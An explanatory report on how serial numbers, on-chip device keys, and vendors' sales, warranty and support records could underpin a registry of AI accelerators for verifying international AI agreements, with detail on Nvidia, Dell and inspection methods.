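# Serial numbers, warranty registration and repair records as a basis for chip-level accounting

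## What chip-level accounting is and why existing records might serve

Chip-level accounting means keeping a list of individual AI accelerators that records each one's identity, owner and location. Accelerators are processors, such as Nvidia's H100, built for training AI models and running them (inference). Interest in such lists comes from arms control. If states agree to limit AI development, each will want evidence that the others comply, and accelerators are an obvious thing to check. They are physical objects that cost tens of thousands of dollars each, few companies can make them, and frontier training takes thousands of them at a time.

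Nobody is publicly known to keep a worldwide list of AI chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) put the number of relevant chips already in existence in the millions and knew of no central tracking beyond uncertain public estimates. But companies already keep parts of such a list for their own purposes. Manufacturers put serial numbers on their products, server companies record which customer has a support contract for which machine, and repair departments log the units that come back. Some software also sends the manufacturer details of the hardware it runs on. How much of a registry do these records already provide, and how far could an inspector who trusts neither the vendor nor the state rely on them?

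### Levels of assembly and who keeps the books

An accelerator reaches a data center inside several layers of other equipment, and different companies keep records at different layers.

| Level | What it is | Who keeps records of it |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon die | The processor circuit itself, cut from a wafer | The foundry (for Nvidia, chiefly TSMC of Taiwan) |
| Packaged chip | One or more dies on a base, usually with stacks of memory beside them | The assembly and test firm, and the chip designer |
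| Module or card | The package on a small circuit board that plugs into a larger one | The chip designer (Nvidia or AMD, for instance) |
| Baseboard | A board that holds several modules, often eight, and links them | The chip designer and the server maker |
| Server | A chassis with the accelerators, ordinary processors, storage and network cards | The server maker (such as Dell or Supermicro), the distributor and the operator |
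| Rack | A cabinet of servers, sometimes wired to work as one machine | The server maker and the operator |

People use "chip" for several of these. From here on, it means the packaged processor on its module or card. This is the sensible unit for accounting because it is the smallest piece a technician can readily remove from one machine and use in another.

Counts of dies, servers or racks have to be converted to give a count of chips. Nvidia's Blackwell processors hold two dies in each package, so a foundry's count of good dies is about double the number of chips. A common type of H100 server holds eight chips under one server serial number, and a GB200 NVL72, a rack-sized Nvidia machine, holds 72. A sales file that shows 1,000 units could therefore mean 1,000 chips or 72,000, depending on whether the seller counted chips or racks.

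No company has records of a chip's whole path from factory to rack. A foundry knows how many wafers it processed and for which designer, but not where the chips ended up. The designer knows its direct customers, who are often server makers. The server maker can know which chips went into which server and who first bought it, and a distributor may know the next buyer. The data center operator knows the room and rack of its own machines only. Tracing a chip along the whole path requires joining these records, which works only where two companies recorded the same number for the same object.

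Some chips skip most of this chain. *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* (Cheng, 2024), a study of a possible US registry for the research group Convergence Analysis, put the combined market share of Nvidia and AMD in high-end AI chips above 95 percent. Cheng found that most other designers kept their chips in house and sold cloud access to them. When the same company designs and operates the chips, there is no sale and no outside customer with a warranty, so the company's own records may be the only ones that show where the chips went after the factory.

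### Totals, lists and two kinds of error

An item-level inventory has one entry for each chip. Recording only a total is cheaper, but totals are easy to cheat. Suppose an operator declares 5,000 chips in each of two buildings but has secretly sold 1,000 from the second. If inspectors visit the buildings on different days, the operator can move 1,000 chips from the first to the second between visits, and the inspectors will count 5,000 both times. With an item-level inventory, they would see that 1,000 of the chips in the second building are listed for the first, and that 1,000 listed for the second are missing. To hide the sale, the operator would also have to forge the chips' identities.

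The book inventory is the set of units that should be present according to the records, before anyone looks. Nuclear inspectors use the same term. For one site:

*book inventory = chips on the last verified list + chips received − chips shipped out − chips destroyed*

Each term rests on somebody's paperwork. An unreported shipment leaves the book inventory too large, and an unreported delivery leaves it too small.

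Completeness is the property that every unit that exists is on the list. In symbols, let *L* be the set of chips on the list and *E* the set of chips that exist. The list is complete if *E* is contained in *L*. This leaves an inspector with two errors to look for:

- A listed chip is absent: it has an entry in *L*, but it is not at the place the entry gives.
- An existing chip was never listed: it belongs to *E* and has no entry in *L*.

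Missing chips and unlisted chips can cancel out in a total. If 300 listed chips have left a building and 300 unlisted ones have arrived, the count will still match the number on the list.

Absent and unlisted chips also call for opposite procedures. To catch an absent chip, the inspector picks entries from the list and asks to see those chips. An unlisted chip has no entry to pick, so the inspector has to start from the hardware and check it against the list. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, calls the first procedure a "diversion detection inspection". Inspectors choose a random sample of identifiers from those reported at a facility, and the operator must give access to the matching chips. In the second, an "undeclared item inspection", they count the chips in the server rooms, read the identifiers of some, and search the areas where the operator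 reports no chips. Meanwhile, other inspectors watch the exits in case someone is moving hardware to avoid the search.

All of this happens at sites the state has declared. For undeclared data centers, Baker has to rely on satellites, monitoring of equipment purchases, human sources and challenge inspections, which are visits to a specific suspected site.

The nuclear record suggests that the unlisted item is the more dangerous of the two errors. Baker found no case in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards, the standard inspection system for states without nuclear weapons. But the same system, which focused on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Baker counts four states where international inspectors investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities, and routine inspection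 did not lead them there in any of the four. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the inspectors learned of the facilities mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, they were working under special powers from the UN Security Council after the Gulf War. The comparison has limits, since few of these states had accepted the stronger inspection rules that came later, but it suggests that checking only what a state declares is not enough.

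Vendor records matter mostly because they can reveal chips that an operator has not declared. Inspectors can use the operator's own declaration to look for listed chips that are absent, but they need a second list from someone else to look for unlisted ones. If a designer's files show 40,000 chips shipped to buyers in a country and the country declares 31,000, then 9,000 need explaining, and serial numbers would show which ones. Some will have been resold abroad or scrapped, and inspectors can start by looking for the rest. This method cannot detect a chip that is missing from both lists.

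### What the registry proposals ask for

The main proposals differ on whether the hardware needs a new identifier. Baker's scheme would require states to ensure that advanced AI chips on their territory always carry certain design features, including a unique identifier. States would report the existence, location, specifications and identifiers of these chips, and of the machines that make chips, to an international organization. Chips of data-center quality would be allowed only in production plants, data centers, storage sites and destruction facilities, or in transit between them for a limited time. Baker presents the scheme to show that verification could work with methods close to those of nuclear arms control, and says that it is not a policy suggestion.

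*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes an international chip registry that also involves a new marking. Producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer to a ledger, which auditors would use to detect diversion and work out who was liable. The factory could add a physical identifier to each chip, though the paper says it is an open question how to do this cheaply without damaging the chip. One idea is a physically unclonable function, which identifies a device by tiny variations from its manufacture. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 mechanisms, mentions the same technique and rates chip registries "near-term", meaning that they need engineering work but no fundamental research.

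Sastry and colleagues also consider "ghost chips", which are made but never registered. They think these are unlikely near the state of the art because a secret factory would be very hard to build. A known factory could still under-report its output, so they suggest instruments on the production line and checks on purchases of materials. A registry that starts at the factory has a fair chance of being complete for future chips, but it would not cover the millions already sold.

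Other proposals use existing identifiers and records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. Under Article V, each state must submit a register of its large chip clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. The register gives the location, type and quantity of the chips, how they are connected, and their "serial or other unique identifiers where available". States must give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer and wait for approval, except in emergencies. Broken chips count as working ones until the treaty's technical body has arranged certification of their destruction. The draft's commentary suggests that governments first locate the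 chips using sources such as distributors' sales records.

The draft requires serial numbers only "where available". If an operator has no serial number for a chip, or claims to have none, the entry gives only a type and a quantity, so that part of the register is again just a total. The draft also covers only clusters that exceed the computing capacity of 16 H100s or their combined memory, which in practice means three eight-chip H100 servers in one building or a single GB200 NVL72. It does not require registration of loose chips below that threshold, partly because Scher and colleagues do not expect many to be left over once the clusters are registered.

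*OHGOOD*, a proposal for an international non-profit register of chip owners, recommends starting with the serial numbers that most makers already issue. These could later be upgraded to identifiers that are hard to remove, hard to forge and readable by software, ideally with a secret key inside the chip. Its rules for transfers are useful for any registry. The buyer has to confirm each sale, because otherwise a seller could report chips as sold and keep them. To give owners a financial incentive to stay registered, the maker pays a deposit on each new chip, perhaps 5 percent of its cost, and whoever owns the chip receives the money in installments over the following years. An unclaimed deposit suggests that a chip has dropped out of the records.

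Cheng's version is a US domestic registry that would record chips at manufacture and require reports of later transfers. He thought on-chip security features would be hard to build and could probably be bypassed, so he did not expect a US government to require them. Registration at manufacture would be simple, since only two or three American companies would have to comply. Transfer reports would be much harder, because the United States has no precedent for requiring them when one foreign organization sells to another. The think tank CNAS (2024) also recommended that the US government use a chip registry and random chip inspections to deal with smuggling.

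A register due in 120 days has to use identifiers already printed on the hardware or stored in it, because new hardware would take too long. Scher and Thiergart estimate that newly designed accelerators would take more than a year to replace a large fraction of those in use, and Scher and colleagues expect on-chip mechanisms to need two to five years of development before they could withstand covert tampering by a capable state. Scher and Thiergart think a registry of chip owners and locations, with inspectors checking a random sample, is technically feasible in under a year, though they expect the access it requires to be politically difficult.

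Vendor records are easier to obtain than to trust. Every vendor answers to some government, so a Chinese inspector has no reason to take Nvidia's files at face value, nor an American inspector Huawei's. An honest vendor can also hold false records. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. If so, TSMC's production figures for those orders may have been right while the customer's name was wrong. Other records will probably also be better evidence that a chip exists than of who has it. Records made years before anyone negotiated a treaty are less likely to misstate the number of chips, because companies had little reason then to deceive treaty inspectors, but smugglers already had every reason to falsify the buyer.

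## Identifiers on the hardware: labels, stored serial numbers and device keys

An eight-chip H100 server has at least ten serial numbers that matter for chip accounting: one for the server, one for the baseboard and one for each of the eight modules. Each chip also has identifiers that are not printed on any label, and a secret key used to verify its identity. A label printer is enough to copy the number on the carton, but copying the secret key would probably require a specialist laboratory.

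### From the carton to the silicon

The carton usually has a label with the server's model and serial number. Inspectors in a warehouse can read it without opening anything, but it is evidence only about the carton. The server has another label on its chassis, the metal case. The server maker's build records can link the chassis number to the modules that left the factory in that case. However, the chassis number stays the same if a technician later moves modules to another machine, and anyone can move the label itself.

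The baseboard has its own serial number, stored in a small memory chip. An inspector can learn little about individual modules from this number, because a technician can replace the modules too.

The most useful printed number for chip-level accounting is the one on the module or card. Nvidia's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) covers the software library that reports on the company's GPUs (graphics processing units, Nvidia's name for its accelerators). The guide describes the serial number as unique worldwide and identical to the one on the GPU board's tag. The library can return this number for any product with an infoROM, a small permanent memory on the board for configuration and state data.

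A part number looks similar to a serial number, but it identifies a type of product and is the same on every board of that type. Inspectors still need it to tell whether a serial number belongs to an H100 or to something much weaker, and how many chips to expect on the board.

Two more identifiers come from the driver, the software through which the operating system controls the GPU. The UUID (universally unique identifier) is a long string of digits and letters, and the Per Device Identifier is a 64-bit number. Nvidia's manual for its nvidia-smi tool describes both as unique to the GPU and notes that the UUID matches no physical label.

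Ansari, citing a RAND report, describes an H100 whose security depends on device keys that Nvidia fuses onto the chip at manufacture. The keys are for confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from whoever runs the machine. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), Nvidia introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and extended it to Blackwell. For A100s and older chips, inspectors would probably have to rely on labels and stored serial numbers.

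| Identifier | Where it is | Who can read it | Power needed? | Bound to | How hard to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carton label | Outside of the box | Anyone near the box | No | The carton | Very easy |
| Chassis serial number | Label, and usually the server's own memory | Anyone near the server; administrators over the network | Only for the stored copy | The case | Easy for the label, harder for the stored copy |
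| Baseboard serial number | Memory on the baseboard | Administrators | Yes | The baseboard | Moderate |
| Module or card serial number | Label and infoROM | Anyone who can see the label; users of the running machine | Only for the stored copy | The board under the chip | Easy for the label, moderate for the stored copy |
| Part number | Label and board memory | As for the serial number | Only for the stored copy | A type of product | No need to copy it, since many units share it |
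| UUID and Per Device Identifier | Returned by the driver | Users of the running machine | Yes | The GPU | Moderate, but false software could return any value |
| Device key | Inside the silicon | Nobody, though a verifier can test for it | Yes | The silicon | Hard |

The last column is a rough judgment, and it assumes that someone cheating wants to copy the identifier onto real hardware. Often a false reading would be enough, and that can be much easier to produce.

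### Ways to read a serial number

*How to Locate the Serial Number of an NVIDIA GPU* (Nvidia, 2023) explains how customers can find the number on the hardware or through software. Nvidia prints the number on every GPU, along with a bar code. On a card, the label is on the rear plate, near the bracket that fastens the card to the case. The same instructions apply to the A800 and H800, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under US export rules. So at least some of the chips that would matter in a US–China agreement have the same kind of label.

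Inspectors can read a label without trusting the operator's software, even on a spare chip in storage. But this is slow, because someone may have to take a card out of its server to see the label. The modules in an eight-chip server sit under heat sinks, so the operator may have to shut the machine down and partly dismantle it. Inspectors could do that for a sample of servers, but it would hardly be practical for a whole data center.

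On a running machine, the command-line tool nvidia-smi is much faster. One query prints the serial number of every GPU in the server that the driver can detect, but a module without power will not appear. A script could collect the numbers from thousands of servers in a few minutes. Nvidia's manual also describes a separate option that lists "excluded" GPUs, and an inspector looking for undeclared chips would want both lists.

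Most data-center servers also have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff manage the machine remotely, even when the main processors are off. Nvidia's guide shows where the GPU serial numbers appear in the controllers' web pages on Dell, HPE and Lenovo servers, but notes that some controllers cannot list them. The GPU may also need to have power for the controller to get a fresh reading. In OpenBMC, an open-source software project for management controllers, developers added code that requests the serial and part numbers from each GPU in a GB200, a Blackwell system, and tries up to three times if the GPU fails to respond.

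Programs can query the controller through Redfish, a standard interface for managing servers over a network. Nvidia's guide shows a sample reply for a baseboard, with a part number, a serial number and a production date of 1 April 2021. Inspectors can compare this date with the board's invoice, because an invoice that records delivery before the production date cannot be genuine.

The guide's samples also show why inspectors should test these methods on real machines before building a register on them. In the samples, the baseboard and one of the GPUs have the same serial number and production date, and the chassis serial number is blank. Nvidia may have pasted in example values, but if real systems returned the same number for a baseboard and a GPU, inspectors could not use the field to tell chips apart. The sample command also skips the check of the controller's security certificate. Technicians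 often do this inside a private network, but inspectors who did so could not be sure which computer had sent the reply.

Server makers already use these readings in everyday support. Dell's *PowerEdge* support article explains how to find the failed GPU in a ten-GPU server: staff take the serial number or UUID from nvidia-smi and look it up in the server's support log, which gives the slot. Numbers from different tools do not always agree. In a Cisco forum thread, *How to use the command display all serial number on cisco ucs*, a customer complained in 2020 that the serial numbers Cisco's management software showed for some GPUs did not match the ones Nvidia had. This is a single, old user report, but inspectors would need to catch such mismatches before comparing a server maker's files with Nvidia's, or they would count one chip as two. A register could avoid the problem by recording both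 numbers.

Boards also accumulate data as they age. According to Nvidia, the infoROM tracks the driver's cumulative running time, and the GPU keeps lifetime counts of memory errors, which owners of Ampere or later GPUs cannot clear with nvidia-smi. Nvidia's management library can also report how many faulty rows of memory a GPU has replaced with spares. If inspectors recorded these figures at each visit, they would expect the figures to stay level or rise. A fall would suggest that a different board was now using the serial number, unless the operator could point to a repair.

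The electronic readings all depend on software that the operator controls. Nvidia calls the stored serial number "immutable", which is fair for normal use, but a dishonest operator could leave the board's memory alone and have the software display whatever number matches the register. The management controller makes this harder because it bypasses the main operating system, but it also belongs to the operator. Inspectors can check stored numbers inexpensively by reading the labels on a random sample of the same machines, although labels are themselves easy to forge.

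### What one serial number counts

Nvidia's reference guide defines the serial number as the board's number. This works for the H100, which has one chip per module or card. But the guide also mentions the Tesla K10, an old card with two GPUs, and Nvidia still warns in the nvidia-smi manual that GPUs on the same board might share a serial number. To identify a single GPU reliably, Nvidia recommends the UUID or the GPU's address on the server's internal bus. The address changes when someone moves the GPU, so only the UUID would be useful in a register.

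Boards with several chips have become important again with Blackwell. HPE sells racks of up to 136 GPUs built on the GB200 NVL4, which connects four Blackwell GPUs and two Nvidia Grace processors on one board. Lenovo's *GB200-NVL4 board replacement (trained technician only)* treats the whole board as one replaceable part, so a technician cannot readily move a single chip to another machine. The smallest piece likely to go missing is a board with four chips, so a register could sensibly have one entry per board, as long as the entry gives the number of chips.

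In GB200 systems, software can find serial numbers for both the board and the GPUs. An OpenBMC configuration file takes the board's serial number, part number and build date from the board's memory, and OpenBMC separately requests a serial number from each GPU. Inspectors would still have to check whether GPUs on the same board return different serial numbers. Querying one tray would probably be enough to establish this for that model.

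A serial number may also identify a compute tray. Nvidia's *Appendix B* lists four GPUs and two Grace processors in each compute tray of a GB300 system, a later version of Blackwell. Lenovo's *GPU problems* page also says that nvidia-smi should show four GPUs when technicians run it on a GB300 NVL72 tray. A rack with 72 GPUs therefore has 18 trays. A list of serial numbers for the rack could have 72 entries for GPUs, 36 for boards with two GPUs each, 18 for trays, or one for the whole rack. Suppose an operator submits 1,800 serial numbers without saying what they identify. If they are tray numbers, an inspector who takes them for GPU numbers will miss 5,400 GPUs.

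Counting UUIDs instead can overstate the number of GPUs. An operator can split a GPU into partitions for different users, up to seven on an H100, and Nvidia's library gives each partition its own UUID. A script that counts every UUID could therefore report seven accelerators where there is only one. Some other fields are unsuitable for a register, such as the "board ID" assigned by the driver, which Nvidia does not guarantee will stay the same after a reboot.

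Newer GPUs can also report where they are in a rack. Nvidia's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2026) lists fields for the serial number of the GPU's chassis, the slot, the tray and the GPU's place within its node. If an operator moves a tray to another rack, the position should change while the GPU's own identifiers stay the same. Position data gives inspectors another way to check the data for consistency, because two GPUs cannot occupy one position, and it helps them find a particular chip. But it comes through the operator's system, so it is no harder to fake than a stored serial number.

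A workable register entry would therefore need more than one number. For an H100, it might include the module's serial number and part number, the UUID, and the chassis and slot. For a board with several chips, it would also need the number of chips and a UUID for each. If a chip has a device key, the entry can also include its public key, which is much stronger evidence than the rest.

### How a device-key challenge works

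A device key is half of a pair. The chip keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign messages. Anyone can have the public key, which serves to check the signatures but not to make them. The maker vouches for the public key with a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to one of its devices. An inspector can then test the chip as follows:

1. The inspector's computer generates a long random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the chip.
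2. The chip combines the nonce with a report on its own state, such as the versions of its firmware, and signs both with its private key.
3. The chip returns the report, the signature and its certificates.
4. The inspector's computer checks the certificates, each of which vouches for the next, back to a root certificate that the maker has published.
5. It uses the public key to check that the signature fits the nonce it sent and the report it received.
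6. It looks up the chip's public key in the register to see which entry it belongs to.

In symbols, let *k* be the private key, *P* the public key, *n* the nonce and *m* the report. The chip returns

*s* = Sign(*k*, *n*, *m*)

and the inspector accepts the reply only if Verify(*P*, *n*, *m*, *s*) is true.

The nonce prevents the operator from replaying an old reply. A 256-bit nonce has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 10⁷⁷. An operator who had recorded a trillion earlier replies would have a chance of roughly 1 in 10⁶⁵ that one of them fitted the new nonce. A stored serial number, however, is the same at every visit, so anyone who has seen it once can supply it again without having the chip.

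In the earlier example, an operator declared 5,000 chips in a building and secretly sold 1,000 of them. If the inspectors collect serial numbers by software, the operator can keep the 1,000 missing numbers in a file and have the machines report them. This doesn't work if the inspectors challenge device keys, because producing the right signatures requires the private keys inside the missing chips.

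Nvidia's documents describe chains of certificates for its network equipment. On its switches, a root authority certifies a second authority at headquarters, which certifies an issuing authority at the factory, which certifies the device. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a similar chain for the ConnectX-9, a network card. The factory puts one certificate into write-protected memory, and the card generates further keys and certificates each time it starts. The last of these keys signs the card's reply to a verifier. Nvidia also provides its certificates through a public web service, so a verifier doesn't have to get copies from the operator.

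According to a reply on Nvidia's developer forum to the question *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the GPU signs measurements of its firmware and fuses, the driver fetches them, and Nvidia's process does not check the driver itself. When a GPU proves its identity, the driver only relays messages. A dishonest driver can block the reply or send the challenge to a different chip, but it cannot sign for a chip whose key it does not have.

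This technology is already on the market. Intel (2026) offers a service that verifies signed reports from H100 and B200 GPUs, including those in multi-GPU machines. Customers use such checks to decide whether a rented machine is safe for their data, and its owner usually wants the check to succeed. A treaty inspector, however, has to consider that the owner may be trying to deceive them.

### Relays, extracted keys and trust in the maker

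A correct signature shows that the right chip replied, but not that the chip is in the room. If the buyer of the 1,000 missing chips were willing to help, the operator could forward each challenge over the internet and return a genuine reply from another country. Inspectors could guard against this by cutting the server's outside connections during the test. Timing the reply also limits how far away the chip can be. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) describes such location checks as a use of existing chip-level attestation.

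A capable state might also extract the private key from a chip, and whoever has the key can sign as that chip from any computer. The Open Compute Project, an industry body that publishes hardware specifications, allows for this risk in its guidance on device identity. In one design it discusses, called Caliptra, the owner can add fresh random data to the device on arrival and derive a new identity key from that data and the factory secret. An attacker who stole the factory secret during shipping could not reproduce the new key. This protects an honest owner from a dishonest supplier, but in a treaty inspection the owner is the suspect and has the chip for years.

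Ansari thinks there is still a substantial gap between today's commercial attestation and a version that could resist a state with physical access to the chips. He argues that the standard should be evidence of tampering, as in nuclear inspections, rather than unbreakable hardware. This seems reasonable for a register. If every chip has a different key, a cheat who needs to account for 1,000 missing chips has to extract 1,000 keys one at a time, and each extraction is delicate. Stealing the maker's signing keys would be far more damaging, since the thief could then certify any number of nonexistent chips.

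The maker could do the same thing deliberately, or under orders from its government. Certificates therefore raise the same problem of trust as a vendor's files. Some devices, such as the ConnectX-9, let customers install their own certificate chains alongside the factory's, but Nvidia (2026) does not support outside certificates on the security chips in its switches.

Inspectors can avoid part of this problem without changing the hardware. At the first visit, they can physically examine a chip, challenge it, and record its public key next to the serial number on its label. If a later challenge yields a valid signature from the same key, that is strong evidence that the chip is the same one, even if inspectors don't trust the maker's certificates. They would still depend on the maker for assurance that the key was inside a genuine chip to begin with and that nobody kept a copy. Recording the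 key and serial number together also helps inspectors match the chip to sales and repair files, which are likely to use the printed serial number rather than the key.

The inspectors must also make sure they are challenging the right component. A GB300 tray contains a TPM, a standard security chip for servers. A signature from a key in the TPM would help identify the tray, but someone could have replaced the GPU board beside it, so each GPU has to sign with its own key.

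### AMD, Huawei and Google

Other makers' accelerators raise many of the same issues. AMD's management software for its Instinct accelerators reports separate serial numbers for the board and the processor, which should help an inspector notice if someone has moved a processor to a different board. Huawei's software for its Ascend accelerators reports a board serial number, but Huawei has sold some cards with several Ascend processors, so inspectors would also have to establish how many processors each serial number covers.

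Google's TPUs are among the chips that mostly stay with the company that designed them. A renter's software runs on a machine that Google manages, so the identifiers it can read do not reliably show which physical chips it is running on. Inspectors would need Google's internal asset records and access to the labels on the boards.

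## Sales, warranty and support records

An inspector can use an identifier to tell which chip they are looking at, but to learn who is supposed to have it, they need the records that companies create when they sell, deliver and support the hardware.

### From shipment to first use

Suppose Nvidia sells an H100 module to Dell, which builds it into an eight-chip server. The server then passes through a distributor and a reseller to a company with a data center abroad. The table shows the records these steps would typically create, though practice varies by contract and country.

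| Step | Record | Who holds it | Serial number | End user | Site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia ships the module | Invoice and packing list | Nvidia and Dell | Usually the module's or baseboard's | Usually not | Dell's factory |
| Dell assembles the server | Build record | Dell or its contract manufacturer | The server's and the modules' | Only if Dell builds to order | No |
| Dell sells to the distributor | Order and invoice | Dell and the distributor | The server's | Sometimes | Often a warehouse |
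| The server crosses a border | Export and customs declarations | Customs agencies, exporter and carrier | Rarely | A named recipient, who may be an intermediary | Delivery address |
| The reseller sells to the customer | Invoice, and a sales report to Dell | Reseller, distributor and Dell | The server's | Yes, if the reseller passes on the name | Customer's address, not always the data center |
| The customer registers for support | Support file | Dell, and Nvidia if it also sold support | The server's at Dell, sometimes one at Nvidia | Yes | Whatever address the customer gives |
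| The operator installs the server | Installation report and asset database | The operator and any outside installer | The server's, and often the modules' | Yes | Room and rack |

Nvidia knows the module's serial number and Dell may know the customer, but only Dell's build record connects the two. Suppose Dell's support file lists 1,000 eight-chip servers at one company. Inspectors could use the build records to list the 8,000 serial numbers they expect to find in the building. Otherwise, they would know only that there should be about 8,000 modules of some kind.

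Neither file changes if the owner later removes 200 modules and sells them. Inspectors would notice the loss only by checking inside the servers.

The vendor's files are also poor evidence of when a chip went into use. Nvidia recommends that customers register their support before installation, so a registered machine may still be in its box. Under the *Services for DGX Products Terms and Conditions* (2023), which cover the servers Nvidia sells under its own name, Nvidia treats installation as complete if a customer buys the installation service from Nvidia or a reseller and does not use it within six months of shipment. An inspector who relied on that record could mistake a server in storage for one in use.

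### The server maker's place in the chain

A data-center module needs power, cooling, ordinary processors and network connections to run. Server makers design, test and sell machines that supply these, and they usually take responsibility for repairs. Under Nvidia's *Enterprise Solution Support Terms and Conditions* (2025), Nvidia will help a customer find out whether a GPU is faulty, but the customer has to arrange a replacement through the server maker. The server maker therefore has more regular contact with the owner than Nvidia does, and its records are probably a better guide to who has the hardware.

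Nvidia may still learn about some of these customers, because its support terms for other makers' systems require customers to register the product. Nvidia and its service providers also exchange customer information to deliver the support.

Resellers can make it harder to trace servers to customers. Dell's ProSupport One support contract for large data centers includes regular reports on service requests and contracts. If the customer bought through a reseller, Dell sends the reports to the reseller and does not divide them by end user, so inspectors who obtained them could not tell from them which customer had which servers.

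DGX systems are better documented. The buyer has to purchase a support plan with the system, and coverage starts the day Nvidia ships the system. For systems with more than four GPUs, the buyer also has to purchase installation from Nvidia, a reseller or an authorized service company. Nvidia uses a site survey form to prepare for installation, and may withhold service if the form is inaccurate or site conditions later change. So for a large DGX system, Nvidia should have a support record from the start and may also have a description of the intended site.

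### Warranty and paid support

A standard warranty comes with the product and is the maker's promise to repair or replace defective hardware for a limited time. Paid support is a separate contract for services such as technical help, software updates and faster replacement. Nvidia provides only the standard hardware warranty to customers without an active support contract.

For inspectors, warranties and paid support differ in when the customer has to identify itself. If nothing breaks during the warranty period, the owner may never contact the maker, and the maker may know only the date of sale and the first buyer. To use paid support, a customer needs an account and usually has to give contact details and an address. Renewing the contract a few years later is some evidence that the customer still has the product, but not proof, because a customer can pay for support on a machine it has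 sold.

Warranty terms also vary by product. The one-year limited warranty in Nvidia's *References and Guidelines* covers networking equipment such as switches and adapters. Nvidia gives a three-year warranty on some workstation cards, including the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Workstation Edition, but only to the original buyer. The owner of an H100 inside a Dell server would normally go to Dell for warranty service.

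### Nvidia's support entitlements

A support entitlement is a record that a named customer may receive support for stated products over a stated period. Armstrong's *Enterprise Support and Services User Guide* (2023), a manual for Nvidia's customers, explains how entitlements work. Its latest listed revision, in March 2025, only updated links.

When Nvidia fulfills an order, it emails the customer a certificate with an activation number and the start and end dates of support. The customer then registers the certificate. Nvidia uses the entitlement to identify the customer's account, the product and its serial number "when applicable". Some entitlements may therefore have no serial number. A software license, for instance, may not be tied to particular hardware. Nvidia's 2025 terms also mention certificates that cover a whole account or cluster. From a certificate for a cluster of 4,000 GPUs,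 inspectors could therefore learn the customer and the quantity without getting a list of the chips.

Nvidia ties each support entitlement to a company rather than a person, and the company cannot transfer it. A company that sells the product loses the support. Customers must notify Nvidia when they move equipment and check that their support is available at the new site, because the services on offer depend on the location. Nvidia needs the hardware's correct address to ship replacements the next business day.

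The 2025 terms add an annual inventory check, which Nvidia calls a "true-up". Nvidia's account manager and the customer count the customer's eligible products together, and the customer pays for support on any new ones. The customer must provide the information within 15 days of the end of the calendar year. A GPU bought on 2 January 2026 might therefore not appear in the count until 15 January 2027, too late for the draft treaty's 90-day updates.

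Its purpose is still close to theirs. Customers pay for support per product, so they have a reason to leave some products out, and Nvidia has a reason to look for them. The terms allow Nvidia to inspect the customer's site and ask for more documents. If Nvidia finds that a customer has underpaid by more than 5 percent, the customer must also pay the reasonable cost of the audit. The right to audit is not evidence that Nvidia audits often. The check also focuses on new purchases, so it is less likely to reveal that a customer has sold hardware.

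### How Dell registers a server

Dell gives every server a Service Tag, a seven-character serial number. According to Dell's *End User Configuration & Deployment*, the customer must buy a separate service agreement for each supported product, including PowerEdge servers. Dell's files are therefore closer to an item-level inventory than they would be if one agreement covered a whole cluster, but the items are servers rather than chips. Dell lets a customer transfer a service contract to a new owner only with the entire system, so the contract does not follow a chip that someone removes and sells.

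When a customer buys directly, Dell registers the product automatically. If the sale goes through a distributor and the distributor's report to Dell names the end customer, Dell changes the registered owner without further paperwork. Dell's guide to this process, which is mainly about PCs, lists several ways it can fail. The reseller may not give the customer's details at the time of purchase, or the distributor may leave them out of its report, where some fields are optional. The automatic process also doesn't cover certain electronic orders. In these cases someone has to submit a transfer request, and until then the registered owner may be an intermediary.

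Companies that build Dell hardware into their own products create the same problem. Ross Video, which makes broadcast equipment, tells customers to enter it as the previous owner when they transfer Dell products into their own names. If a customer skips the transfer, Dell's records presumably still list Ross Video as the owner of a machine it has sold.

For larger transfers, customers fill in a spreadsheet. Dell's *Bulk Ownership Transfer* gives instructions for each column, again mainly with PCs in mind. Suppose a German company sells 400 eight-chip servers to a company in India, and Dell handles the transfer in the same way:

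1. The company filling in the form enters 400 Service Tags, one per row. A single file can hold up to 5,000, and Dell rejects duplicates.
2. It gives the previous owner's name and selects Germany as the country the servers are coming from.
3. It enters the new owner's name, street address, city and country. For a buyer in India, Dell also requires a tax number.
4. It states the intended use and whether the new owner has links to any country's military. If applicable, it also gives the country where the new owner's parent company has its headquarters.
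5. Dell reviews the request, which can take up to 15 business days for an international transfer.

Dell's file would then list 400 servers under a new owner in India. The servers might contain 3,200 chips, but nobody would have entered any of the chips' serial numbers.

The questions about military links and the parent company are useful because a buyer can conceal its identity by using a local subsidiary. For China and Saudi Arabia, Dell also requires a district, building number and plot number, which inspectors could use to find a particular building. Other fields are much less useful. If the company does not know a contact person at the new owner, Dell lets it enter "Accounts" as the first name and "Payable" as the last. Dell also suggests a dummy email address and a phone number consisting of fives.

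Dell accepts a transfer form from either the old owner or the new one, though it may ask for proof of purchase. *OHGOOD* would require the buyer's confirmation, but Dell has little reason to, since it mainly needs to know who should receive service.

Dell records a product's location separately from its ownership. It assigns each installed product a Location ID based on its address, and products at the same address can share one (Dell, 2025). The customer's administrators can create sub-locations, such as a laboratory on the third floor. Sub-locations would help inspectors find a server in a large building, but the customer writes these details and can change them at any time.

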